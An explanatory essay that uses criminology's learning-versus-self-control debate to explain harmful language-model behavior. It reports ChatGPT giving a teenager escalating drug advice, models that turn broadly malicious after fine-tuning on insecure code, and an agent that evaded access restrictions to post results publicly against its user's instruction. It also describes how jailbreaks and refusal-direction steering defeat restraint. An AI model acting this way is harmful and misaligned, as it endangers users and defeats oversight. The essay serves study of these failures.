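# Is harmful AI behavior learned content or a failure of restraint?

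## How language models learn to write and to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons or illegal drugs. The models sometimes help anyway, and occasionally they write something hostile that nobody asked for. One explanation is that a model learned this behavior from its training data. Another is that the training meant to restrain it was too weak. Criminologists have long had a similar debate about whether offenders learn crime from others or lack the self-control that stops most people, though AI researchers seldom draw the comparison.

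Both explanations came up after a death in California. According to SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), an 18-year-old named Sam Nelson asked ChatGPT in November 2023 how much kratom, a widely sold painkiller, would give him a strong high. The chatbot refused and pointed him to a health professional. He kept returning to the subject over the next 18 months, and ChatGPT began to suggest amounts, help him plan further drug use and encourage him. He died in May 2025 from a combination of alcohol, kratom and the sedative Xanax, hours after asking the chatbot about kratom and Xanax. His parents sued OpenAI a year later, alleging that ChatGPT prescribed the combination without warning of the risk, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*. The logs that SFGATE read do contain warnings, including one about alcohol, next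 to a suggested amount of Xanax.

Rob Eleveld, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the data. He told SFGATE there was "zero chance" that general-purpose models could ever be safe on such questions, because they had taken in everything on the internet, much of it false. Some wording in the logs fits his account. ChatGPT's advice on cough syrup referred to "plateaus", a word Reddit users favor for levels of intoxication. OpenAI has explained failures in long conversations differently. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, a spokesperson said that safeguards work best in short, common exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". That statement followed the death of a different teenager, but it also fits Nelson's logs, since ChatGPT at first refused to answer him. In May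 2026, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses on its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Harmful behavior can be both learned content and a failure of restraint. ChatGPT could not have given drug advice unless training had supplied the material, and at first something stopped it from giving that advice. How much weight each explanation deserves depends on what the different stages of training put into a model.

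### The stages of training

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 only if it has some method for multiplication, and that continuing a story requires it to represent what the characters believe and want. They use the word "persona" for a character that a model can write as.

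Pretraining produces a base model, which has no settled habit of answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead. Given a question about locks, it may produce an answer, five more questions or the rest of a forum argument. Developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by formatting the input as a dialogue and letting the model fill in the assistant's lines.

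Many developers add midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller, selected set of documents, often including code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Some researchers also use this stage to influence a model's behavior. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes training on documents that present a fact, rule or motivation for the model to learn. These documents read like ordinary pretraining text, with no user or assistant turns.

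Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually by several methods in a row. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to sample requests. In preference training, they use comparisons between answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the first model's weights. Another version, direct preference optimization, takes less compute and trains on the preferred and rejected answers without that second model. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

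Language models learn to refuse requests largely during post-training. Developers include dangerous requests in the training data and demonstrate or reward responses that decline them. They can also omit this training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose makers removed safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. Other developers train for a whole character. Anthropic has written a "constitution" describing what Claude should be like, and Claude uses it to generate example conversations, responses and rankings for training later models.

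The training stages differ greatly in size. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models at every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and another 50 to 100 billion to teach the models to handle long documents. For the larger of the two model sizes, these stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The team deliberately included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning in the midtraining data, so the base model had been trained on assistant-like text well before post-training began.

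The term "fine-tuning" on its own usually means further training of a finished model on a small, specific dataset. A company might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records, for example. These datasets can be tiny compared with those used in pretraining. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 requests for each subject they studied.

### Four kinds of harmful behavior

People use "harmful behavior" for several things that may have different causes. One is harmful compliance, in which the model gives harmful help that a user asked for. Most of the troubling exchanges in Nelson's logs are of this kind. The purpose comes from the user, and the model should have refused at an identifiable point.

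Unprompted malice is a malicious answer to an innocent request. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a user who needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. Ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work. A copy that researchers had fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice put robbing a bank first on its list. Emergent misalignment is broadly malicious behavior like this that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Definitions vary in strictness. Wang and colleagues count an answer only if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. They don't count a stated desire for more power by itself.

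Toxic text includes slurs, insults and threats. A base model that continues an abusive forum thread may well write more abuse because that is the likely continuation, even though nobody has asked it for help. Researchers often measure toxicity with automatic classifiers that react to wording, so a villain's speech in a story can be rated as toxic as a real insult. Toxicity overlaps with harmful compliance when a user requests hate speech and the model writes it.

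The remaining kind is misconduct by models acting as agents, which run commands and edit files over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model, working on an ordinary research benchmark, got around restrictions on outside access and posted its results publicly. Its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for public posting. Nobody had requested harm, and the model used improper means to pursue a legitimate goal.

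### Knowledge, disposition and restraint

Suppose a user asks a model how to get through a neighbor's locked door, and the model doesn't give working instructions. It may lack the knowledge, meaning that no input would get correct instructions out of it. Or it may have the knowledge, but something is holding it back on this occasion. Disposition, the tendency to do harm in ordinary use without a request or special pressure, is separate from both knowledge and restraint. A locksmith knows how to open the door but has no inclination to burgle anyone. A helpful-only model also has the knowledge, and its developers have removed much of the restraint, but neither fact shows whether it is disposed to malice.

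A model that lacks harmful knowledge can look the same from the outside as one that has it but withholds it. A jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, can help to tell them apart. If the jailbreak produces accurate instructions, the model already had the knowledge. A failed jailbreak is harder to interpret, because the model may have withheld the knowledge or never had it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both willingness and useful detail, so a model that agrees but offers nothing usable scores low. This is a sensible measure of danger, but a low score alone does not show whether willingness or useful detail was missing.

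### Looking inside a model

Behavior alone leaves many questions open, so researchers also study a model's internal activity. As a model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed while it runs, activations change with every input. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which one property varies, such as how strongly the model tends to refuse. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents a recognizable concept.

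Single neurons are poor guides to these concepts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives this as the reason for using sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, also called latents. People or other models then name each latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and identifying what they have in common. A label like "toxic persona" is therefore an interpretation, and another reader might describe the same latent differently.

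A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a request is dangerous, from the model's activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the model, but the model's behavior may not depend on it (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026).

To test what causes a behavior, researchers can steer the model, which means adding or subtracting a feature or direction while it runs. Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (4, 3) on dangerous requests and (1, −1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction of length 1 is *d* = (0.6, 0.8). An input's position along *d* is found by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of *d* and adding the results. This gives 4.8 for the dangerous average and −0.2 for the harmless one. In this example, the model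 refuses whenever the value exceeds 3.

A new request produces activations (2, 1). Its value is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the model answers. A researcher then adds 2*d*, which changes the activations to (3.2, 2.6) and raises the value to 4, and the model refuses. When the researcher subtracts 4*d* from the dangerous average, its value falls to 0.8 and the model no longer refuses. The researcher has shown that this direction can control refusal.

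Steering a feature can change a model's behavior even if the model does not normally use that feature. Adding 20*d* would push the new request to 22, far beyond anything an ordinary input produces, and a change that large can trigger processes that play no part in normal operation. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) separate the claim that steering a feature changes behavior from two stronger claims: that the feature's natural values are enough to produce the behavior, and that the model relies on the feature in its ordinary computation. They test the stronger claims by swapping values between matched inputs. For example, a more realistic model might refuse 90% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 80 points. If copying the natural "dangerous" value into harmless requests raises refusals from 10% to 30%, the feature accounts for 20 of the 80 points,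 or a quarter of the gap. Copying the "harmless" value into dangerous requests shows how much refusal is lost without the "dangerous" value. A small loss would not prove that the model ignores the feature, since other components may carry the same information. OpenAI also notes that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or stop abruptly.

Researchers prune a model by setting chosen weights to zero, then test which abilities suffer. Orgad and colleagues choose the weights by multiplying each one by the gradient of the model's error on a harmful response, which estimates how much less likely that response would become without the weight. They leave in place any weights that also matter for harmless tasks. If harmful answers drop sharply and other abilities survive, the harmful behavior needed the removed weights. Orgad and colleagues claim that these weights are necessary for the behavior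 but not sufficient, because a model that kept only them would not work.

These tools describe a model after training. A feature that influences malicious behavior may have formed in pretraining or fine-tuning, and finding it does not show which documents produced it. OpenAI trained its sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations because its researchers suspected that the important features form in pretraining. To trace a behavior to its source, researchers usually have to change the training data and retrain the model. They can add documents or use data filtering, which removes chosen kinds of text before training.

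### Three views of the cause

The learned-content view is that models misbehave because they learned from training data how to misbehave, or learned to play characters who do. The restraint view is that the capacity for harm is always present, and models misbehave when restraint is weak or absent. The learned-character view is that restraint is itself learned, as a trait of the character the model plays.

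## Learned offending or weak self-control: the debate in criminology and what it predicts

The learned-content view and the restraint view both resemble theories of crime that criminologists have been testing for decades. Those theories are about people, but they are useful here because they make different predictions about when harm should occur, and much of that difference also applies to language models.

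### Crime as something people learn

The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced his theory of differential association in 1939 and later refined it into nine propositions. *The Importance of Friendships*, by Meehan and Osborn, lists all nine. Sutherland held that people learn crime by communicating with others, mostly family and close friends, through the same mechanisms by which they learn anything else. A future burglar learns both techniques, which may be very simple, and the motives, attitudes and excuses that make burglary seem reasonable.

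Sutherland used the word "definitions" for attitudes toward the law, which some of a person's companions treat as something to obey and others as something to ignore. His theory's central proposition is that a person becomes delinquent because definitions favorable to breaking the law outweigh unfavorable ones. If a teenager has heard 30 remarks in favor of shoplifting and 50 against it, the theory predicts that the teenager won't steal. If the teenager had heard only 10 of the disapproving remarks, the balance would tip toward theft, even though nobody had said anything more in its favor. Sutherland therefore blamed isolation from law-abiding influences as well as contact with criminal ones.

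Sutherland thought that some influences count more than others, depending on how often they occur, how long they last, how early in life they come and how much prestige the person they come from has. He doubted that anyone could easily turn this into a formula. Without one, the theory is hard to refute, because nobody can count the definitions for and against breaking the law in a real person's life.

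Two of his less famous propositions also matter for language models. He thought that associations with no bearing on crime have little or no effect on whether a person becomes criminal. He also denied that general needs explain crime, since the same need for money that may lead a thief to steal leads honest people to work.

In 1966, Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers used B. F. Skinner's psychology of reward and punishment to explain how this learning happens. Akers later developed their account into social learning theory, which has four components. Differential association is the company a person keeps, and definitions are the attitudes the person takes from it. Differential reinforcement is the balance of rewards and punishments the person has experienced or expects. Imitation is copying other people, especially those who matter to the person. A boy whose older brother steals cars may watch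 him do it, hear him say that the owners have insurance anyway, try it himself and win his brother's approval. In a different family, he would have learned not to steal through the same four processes.

Most offenders know that other people disapprove of what they do, and many feel guilty afterward. In 1957 Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that offenders learn "techniques of neutralization", justifications that make an exception for the act in question. An offender may deny responsibility, deny that anyone suffered, say that the victim deserved it, accuse critics of hypocrisy, or appeal to a higher loyalty, such as loyalty to friends. Sykes and Matza argued that people can use these justifications before a crime as well as after it, and that using them beforehand makes the crime more likely.

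### Crime as what happens without restraint

Control theories instead try to explain why people conform to society's rules (Taylor, 2001, *Relationship Between Social and Self-Control*). Travis Hirschi's well-known 1969 version emphasized people's ties to others, especially their families. In 1990, he and Michael Gottfredson published *A General Theory of Crime*, which treats restraint as a trait of the individual.

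Gottfredson and Hirschi assumed that people naturally seek pleasure and avoid pain. Crime often provides a quick reward, so the wish to commit it needs no special explanation. In *Are We Wired to Take Risks?*, Cale describes two young people who pass a parked car with its windows down and a $50 note on the seat. Both could use the money, but only one takes it. A control theorist wants to know what stopped the other.

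Gottfredson and Hirschi attribute offending to low self-control. In their account, children acquire self-control mainly from parents who watch them, notice bad behavior and correct it, which teaches them to resist impulses without help. If the parents are too overworked or indifferent to do this, or are harsh and inconsistent, the child grows up with low self-control. A person's self-control relative to others is largely fixed by about the age of ten. Everyone may become more restrained with age, but a child who has less self-control than classmates will tend to become an adult who has less than other adults.

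The theory is "general" because this one trait should explain nearly every kind of offense, as well as legal behavior that offers a quick reward but causes harm later, such as smoking or heavy gambling. A person with low self-control might hit other children at six, steal cars at sixteen and drive drunk at thirty as new opportunities come along. Gottfredson and Hirschi also thought that most crimes need little planning or skill, so the techniques that offenders learn in Sutherland's theory have only a small role in theirs.

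Social learning theory and self-control theory differ on human nature. In social learning theory, people have no natural tendency toward crime or away from it, and they must learn a motive for it. In self-control theory, people have the motive from the start and must learn restraint. Learning is important in both theories, so evidence that upbringing affects crime fits both. If a neglected child becomes a thief, Akers would look for what the child learned from someone else, while Gottfredson and Hirschi would point to the restraint the child never learned at home.

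The two theories differ more clearly over friendship. Delinquent teenagers tend to have delinquent friends, as social learning theory predicts if friends teach each other to offend. Control theorists reply that delinquent teenagers choose each other as friends. Meehan and Osborn conclude that both explanations are probably partly true.

### What the evidence supports

Much of the evidence consists of correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *Empirical Status of Gottfredson and Hirschi's General Theory of Crime* (Pratt and Cullen, 2000) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 21 studies covering 49,727 people. The average correlation between low self-control and crime or similar behavior was above 0.20, which made low self-control one of the strongest known correlates of crime. The relationship held across different kinds of people and different ways of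 measuring self-control. However, variables from social learning theory still helped explain offending after the studies had accounted for self-control. The relationship was also weaker in studies that followed people over time, which Gottfredson and Hirschi had not expected.

*It's Time* (Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley, 2017), a newer meta-analysis of 99 studies from 2000 to 2010 with more than half a million participants, found a stronger relationship between self-control and deviance. The average correlation was 0.415 in studies that measured both at the same time and 0.345 in studies that followed people over time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so self-control accounts for about 17% of the variation in deviance in the first group of studies and 12% in the second.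 That is a lot for a single trait, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The two meta-analyses are not directly comparable because Vazsonyi and colleagues adjusted for unreliable measurement, an adjustment that tends to raise correlations. Vazsonyi and colleagues also cite a 2012 meta-analysis by de Ridder and colleagues, which used two questionnaires and found correlations with deviance of only 0.15 to 0.25. All of these meta-analyses found a relationship, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

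Other parts of the theory have held up less well. Vazsonyi and colleagues cite research attributing between 55% and 66% of the variation in self-control to heredity, which suggests that parenting explains less of it than Gottfredson and Hirschi claimed. The evidence on whether self-control is stable is mixed. In one study, more than 1,000 children kept roughly the same rank from preschool to fifth grade, even as their self-control improved overall. Another study measured people five times between ages 10 and 25 and found that the trait was not stable.

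Social learning theory has similar support. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Travis Pratt and another group of colleagues found fairly strong relationships between offending and two of Akers's components, differential association and definitions, and only modest ones for reinforcement and imitation. A more recent meta-analysis by Pusch, which Meehan and Osborn describe, covered 116 studies of violence in teenage relationships. Teenagers were more likely to report such violence if their friends committed it or if they had seen violence at home. These correlations have the weakness already mentioned, that violent teenagers may choose violent friends.

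Researchers can get better evidence of whether weak self-control causes offending by trying to improve it. *Self-control interventions for children under age 10 for improving self-control* (Piquero, Jennings and Farrington, 2010) reviewed programs that teach young children to manage their impulses and recommended continuing them. A 2016 update, which brought the total to 41 studies, found small to moderate average effect sizes of 0.32 for self-control and 0.27 for delinquency. The self-control figure may be too high, because some studies with disappointing results appear to have gone unpublished. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such programs, delinquency fell less in groups made up mostly of boys, who commit most of the delinquency.

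Parent training also seems to reduce offending. A meta-analysis of 78 studies found an average effect equivalent to 32 out of 100 children offending in the trained groups, compared with 50 out of 100 in the others. Together these programs are better evidence than any correlation that something adults do in early childhood can prevent crime, but they don't entirely show what that something is. A program that teaches a child to wait for a turn also teaches that grabbing is wrong, which Akers could call an unfavorable definition.

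### Whether young offenders teach each other new crimes

Juvenile institutions have a reputation as schools of crime. Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2007), in *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, tested that reputation with records on 8,216 people aged 17 or younger who left 169 juvenile facilities in Florida between July 1997 and June 1999. For each of ten types of crime, they asked whether spending time with people who had committed it made a young person more likely to be charged with the same type of crime within a year of release.

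Bayer and colleagues compared young people within the same facility, because officials send similar offenders to the same places, which would make a simple comparison between facilities misleading. Each facility's population changed as some sentences ended and others began, so two burglars in the same building might have quite different companions. The comparison works if the timing of a person's arrival is as good as random. To check this, Bayer and colleagues tested whether the traits that predict reoffending also predicted a person's companions, and they found almost no connection within facilities.

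Young people who already had a burglary on their record faced a new burglary charge 13.6% of the time. The estimated effect of exposure for them was 0.19, meaning that going from no burglars among their companions to only burglars would raise that chance by 19 percentage points. A typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation) was much smaller, at 16 percentage points, and raised the chance of a new burglary charge by about 3 points (0.19 × 0.16), from 13.6% to 16.6%. For serious drug offenses, the same calculation gives a rise from 28.5% to 31.6%. Bayer and colleagues also found effects of this kind for petty theft, minor drug offenses, aggravated assault and serious sex offenses.

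Those effects appeared only among people who had committed the same type of crime before. For everyone else, none of the ten types showed a statistically significant increase, and the estimates were negative as often as positive. Across all ten types combined, the effect was 0.111 for people with a history of the crime and 0.006 for those without one. Exposure reinforced criminal behavior people already had, but the data don't show that they learned new types of crime from it.

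This result fits neither theory well. If people learn crime from their companions, a car thief who spends months among burglars should become somewhat more likely to burgle. Companions shouldn't make much difference to anyone if a fixed trait explains offending. The young offenders in the records also tended to specialize, which one general trait doesn't explain by itself. For every type of crime except serious weapons offenses, having committed it before significantly predicted doing it again, and did so better than other kinds of criminal experience.

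Bayer and colleagues suggest that people with experience of a crime already have the skills and contacts to profit from it, so advice is more useful to them. A car thief may learn just as much about burglary but never use it. In that case the facility did teach him about burglary, but the arrest records wouldn't show it. Everyone in the study had already offended, so the results don't show whether such companions would corrupt a teenager who had never been in trouble.

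### The charge of circularity

A year after self-control theory was published, Akers (1991), in *Self-control as a general theory of crime*, predicted that it would have a large influence but urged Gottfredson and Hirschi to deal with "the tautology problem". They had not clearly defined low self-control in their book. They had described the kinds of things that people with low self-control do, including crime. Explaining a man's thefts by his low self-control is circular if the thefts are also the evidence for it.

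In *In Defense of Self-Control* (2000), a response to the criminologist Gilbert Geis, Hirschi and Gottfredson defined self-control as concern for the long-term consequences of one's acts. Because that definition doesn't mention crime, researchers can measure the trait through other behavior or through questionnaires. One early study used failure to wear a seat belt as the measure and found that it was associated with drunk driving. In *Testing the General Theory of Crime* (1993), Hirschi and Gottfredson had already welcomed that study and another that used a questionnaire as reasons to explore their idea further. The questionnaire, by Harold Grasmick and colleagues, asks people how much they agree with a series of statements, including one about often acting on the spur of the moment. It became the most widely used measure of self-control.

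The reply deals with part of the problem. A person can neglect a seat belt without breaking into houses, so a correlation between the two is a real finding. But the reply also treats "criminal and analogous behaviors" as the conceptual equivalent of low self-control, while admitting that the match is imperfect. It accepts that some terrorism and espionage, in which people pursue distant goals with great patience, may not fit the theory. It proposes testing whether people who commit these offenses are also more likely than others to do other deviant things.

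The same problem arises with language models. Weak safety training can explain why a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon only if researchers can measure the strength of the restraint separately from the harmful answers. They could, for instance, measure activity along a refusal direction inside the model before it writes anything, then check whether low values predict harmful answers to new requests.

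### When self-control comes into play

Per-Olof Wikström developed situational action theory partly to end the standoff between individual and environmental explanations of crime. *Violence as Situational Action* (Wikström and Treiber, 2009) applies the theory to violence. It describes people as rule-followers who first perceive certain actions as options and then choose among them. Both steps depend on the person's own moral rules (beliefs about what is right or wrong in a given situation) and on the rules of the setting.

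Four people in a bar might react differently to a stranger's rude remark. The first never thinks of hitting him, so it makes no difference how much self-control she has. The second feels like hitting him but believes it would be wrong. The outcome depends on self-control, which stress or drink may weaken. The third sees nothing wrong with hitting someone who is rude. He has no rule of his own to enforce, so only the fear of consequences, such as arrest, might stop him. The fourth has been in so many bar fights that he swings without thinking. In the theory, self-control and fear of consequences matter only when people deliberate, so neither does much to stop a habit.

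This account incorporates both older theories. People learn moral rules, and those rules largely determine whether they see an offense as an option. Restraint then matters for some people in some situations. The account also explains why two people with equally poor self-control may behave very differently when they see $50 left on a car seat.

Researchers still disagree about whether strong moral standards increase or reduce the effect of self-control. Most studies find that self-control makes more difference among people with weaker moral standards. Supporters say this confirms the theory, since people with strong standards rarely see crime as an option. But Wikström and Treiber define self-control as stopping oneself from doing what conflicts with one's *own* morality. On that definition, a person with very weak standards, like the third person in the bar, should have little use for it.

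### What the theories predict about language models

Social learning theory most closely matches the learned-content view, and self-control theory most closely matches the restraint view. Situational action theory has most in common with the learned-character view, because learned standards determine which actions a person considers, but the match is looser because the theory also includes a separate act of self-control. The table extends each theory to AI models. These predictions are not part of the original theories, and other readers might extend the theories differently.

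| Question | Social learning theory | Self-control theory | Situational action theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should researchers find inside a model? | Features for particular harmful acts and for attitudes that approve of them, traceable to training text | One general restraint covering many kinds of harm, with the ability to do harm intact behind it | Two separable steps: whether a harmful answer comes up as an option, and a check that matters only if it does |
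| What should data filtering do? | Reduce harmful behavior, especially if it removes text that approves of harm; removing disapproving text could make things worse | Remove some knowledge but leave restraint as it was, so the model still gives whatever harmful help it can | Help if it changes what the model treats as acceptable; removing facts alone should matter less |
| What should harmless fine-tuning do? | Very little, because neutral material teaches no harmful attitudes | Nothing if restraint is stable; if it does wear away, many kinds of harm should increase together | Little, unless it makes answering a habit that bypasses the check |
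| Why should jailbreaks work? | They supply a justification or call up a setting in which the training text treats harm as normal | They weaken or bypass restraint, so even a meaningless input could work | They make the harmful act seem acceptable, or they interfere with the check |

Under Sutherland's theory, filtering training data to remove bad influences could make a model worse. A forum post that describes a fraud may also contain replies condemning it, and a filter that searches for words about fraud would remove both. If the balance of definitions matters, the model could lose more definitions against fraud than in favor of it. Self-control theory gives no reason to expect this, because on that theory the filter removes only knowledge. Even removing knowledge may not prevent much harm if most harmful acts are as simple as Gottfredson and Hirschi thought most crimes were.

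Fine-tuning on harmless data should be a good test of these theories. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on 5,000 polite answers about cooking, and the chatbot then becomes more willing to help with burglary, fraud and harassment. Social learning theory has difficulty explaining this result, since nothing in the cooking answers favors crime. A general loss of restraint would explain it. That would support Gottfredson and Hirschi's claim that weak self-control leads to offending, but contradict their claim that self-control is stable once formed. Situational action theory suggests that compliance may have become automatic, because every one of the 5,000 examples ends with the chatbot doing as the user asked. In that case, adding some refusals to the cooking data should prevent the problem.

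The two accounts make different predictions about which jailbreaks work. Many people try to persuade a chatbot with a reason, such as that they are writing a novel or that the information will save a life. These reasons resemble techniques of neutralization. If social learning theory is right, a convincing reason should work much better than an irrelevant one, and different reasons should suit different kinds of harm. If a jailbreak instead disables restraint, a string of nonsense characters might work as well as a good excuse, and the same string should work for weapons, drugs and hate speech. Under situational action theory, both can happen, but a persuasive excuse should stop the model from representing the request as wrong, while after a string that disables restraint the model should still represent it as wrong and answer anyway.

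The Florida study also suggests a prediction about fine-tuning on *harmful* examples. If models resemble those young offenders, a small harmful dataset should mostly strengthen behavior the model already had available and do little to create new abilities. A few hundred examples of bad medical advice might then bring out a lot of harmful behavior from pretraining, but they wouldn't teach the model chemistry it had never seen. This prediction doesn't fully favor either side. The harmful examples would have an effect, as a learning theorist expects, but only because the model already had the capacity for harm.

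### Where the comparison breaks down

Gottfredson and Hirschi could leave the motive for crime unexplained because people have appetites without being taught them, as when a toddler grabs a toy. A language model starts as a set of random numbers, with no appetites, and produces gibberish. Pretraining gives it a tendency to continue whatever text it receives, including threats and instructions for fraud. That tendency is the nearest thing a model has to unrestrained human nature, and it comes entirely from training data. Someone who holds the restraint view can therefore claim only that the capacity for harm was present before post-training, not before the model had learned anything.

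Restraint in a model also comes from training. Children learn restraint too, according to self-control theory, but it holds back a desire they did not have to learn. In a model, developers produce both the harmful ability and the refusal by adjusting the same weights, and midtraining may contribute to both. Evidence that post-training taught a model to refuse does not favor the restraint view, because it is also compatible with the learned-content and learned-character views. The views differ over whether that training added a barrier in front of the harmful behavior or changed the character that the model plays.

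Another difference is that a burglar wants the goods for himself, while a chatbot that explains how to pick a lock gains nothing from what the user steals. The chatbot is more like a pharmacist handed a forged prescription, who might fill it out of carelessness, a wish to please or a mistaken belief that it is genuine. None of these requires a criminal motive or a failure to resist an impulse. Theories of offending fit better when a model produces malicious content that nobody requested, or when an agent breaks rules to finish a task. Even then, Hirschi and Gottfredson's definition of self-control is hard to apply, because a chatbot does not live with the long-term consequences of its answers.

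Sutherland's theory is also hard to apply to AI models because he thought that people learn crime mainly in close personal groups, and that impersonal sources such as films and newspapers play a relatively small part. In pretraining, a model has only impersonal sources. If it picks up bad behavior from reading about it, it is learning in a way that Sutherland considered relatively unimportant in people.

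Models are in one respect much easier to study than people. Bayer and colleagues had to rely on accidents in when teenagers served their sentences, because it would be unethical to assign teenagers to live with burglars. AI researchers can train two copies of a model that differ only in a chosen set of documents. They can also count how many of those documents approve of a crime and how many condemn it, whereas Sutherland could never count the approving and condemning messages a person had encountered.

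In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should study AI agents as participants in society, not only as research tools or tools for criminals. He asks whether machines will simply mimic humans and whether theories of human crime will be enough to explain what they do. His main concern is groups of agents that interact without human involvement. For example, two trading agents might collude to distort prices even though neither developer planned it. Because such agents can learn from one another and adapt to one another's behavior, differential association may apply more directly to them than to a single chatbot.

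## The case that harmful behavior is learned content

The strongest form of the learned-content view concerns characters more than facts. Training on a fraud manual teaches a model how to commit fraud, while adding novels, court transcripts and forum threads also teaches it how fraudsters talk, what they think of their victims and what else they are likely to do. On this view, a model misbehaves when its input or later training leads it to act like one of those characters.

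Marks and colleagues give a general version of this idea, which they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a model learns to write as a huge range of real people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a new training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, since training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In one of their cases, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. A person who used those names would probably have lived in the 19th century.

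The same idea can explain good behavior, so it is not unique to the learned-content view. Its explanation of bad behavior depends heavily on emergent misalignment.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nature* an unexpected effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant replied with only code, which contained a security flaw. The users' requests never mentioned security.

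The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in which it said that AI should enslave humans, offered illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker fine-tuned models.

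These percentages come from eight questions that leave plenty of room for harmful answers, and another language model graded the responses. They don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, and Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict harm in practice. The difference from the original model is still striking, because both models were given the same questions and graded the same way.

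To find out what caused the change, the researchers trained other models for comparison. Models trained on secure code did not become malicious, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become broadly malicious when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class.

The assistant's code was the same in both datasets, and only the request differed. Yet the datasets had different effects, which suggests that the models learned more than the content of the answers. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent explains the difference. Someone who secretly adds a security hole to a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes one for a class is probably a teacher. The result fits Sutherland's distinction between the techniques of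 a crime and the attitudes that favor it, though Betley and colleagues don't discuss criminology. Both groups of models were trained on the technique, but only the group whose examples implied a bad attitude became malicious.

### Malice and compliance come apart

Betley and colleagues also tested models whose restraint had been weakened by "jailbreak" fine-tuning, which trains a model to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad malice. The insecure-code models typically kept refusing explicit requests for harm but volunteered malicious answers to harmless questions.

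If a user asks both models how to poison a neighbor and then what to do on a boring afternoon, the compliant model may well explain how to do it, then suggest a walk. The insecure-code model will probably refuse the first question but may answer the second by suggesting something dangerous. If lost restraint fully explained harmful behavior, the model that had stopped refusing should have been the more malicious one.

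A defender of the restraint view could reply that refusal is only one kind of restraint. Training on insecure code may leave refusal intact but damage another barrier that keeps malicious characters out of ordinary conversation. That is possible, but the defender needs a way to detect this barrier without relying on the malicious behavior it is meant to explain. Otherwise the explanation is circular, which is the problem Akers saw in self-control theory.

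Results from base models make the reply harder to defend. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model from Alibaba. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after fine-tuning on secure code. It had never been post-trained to refuse anything, so the fine-tuning could not have removed refusals learned in post-training.

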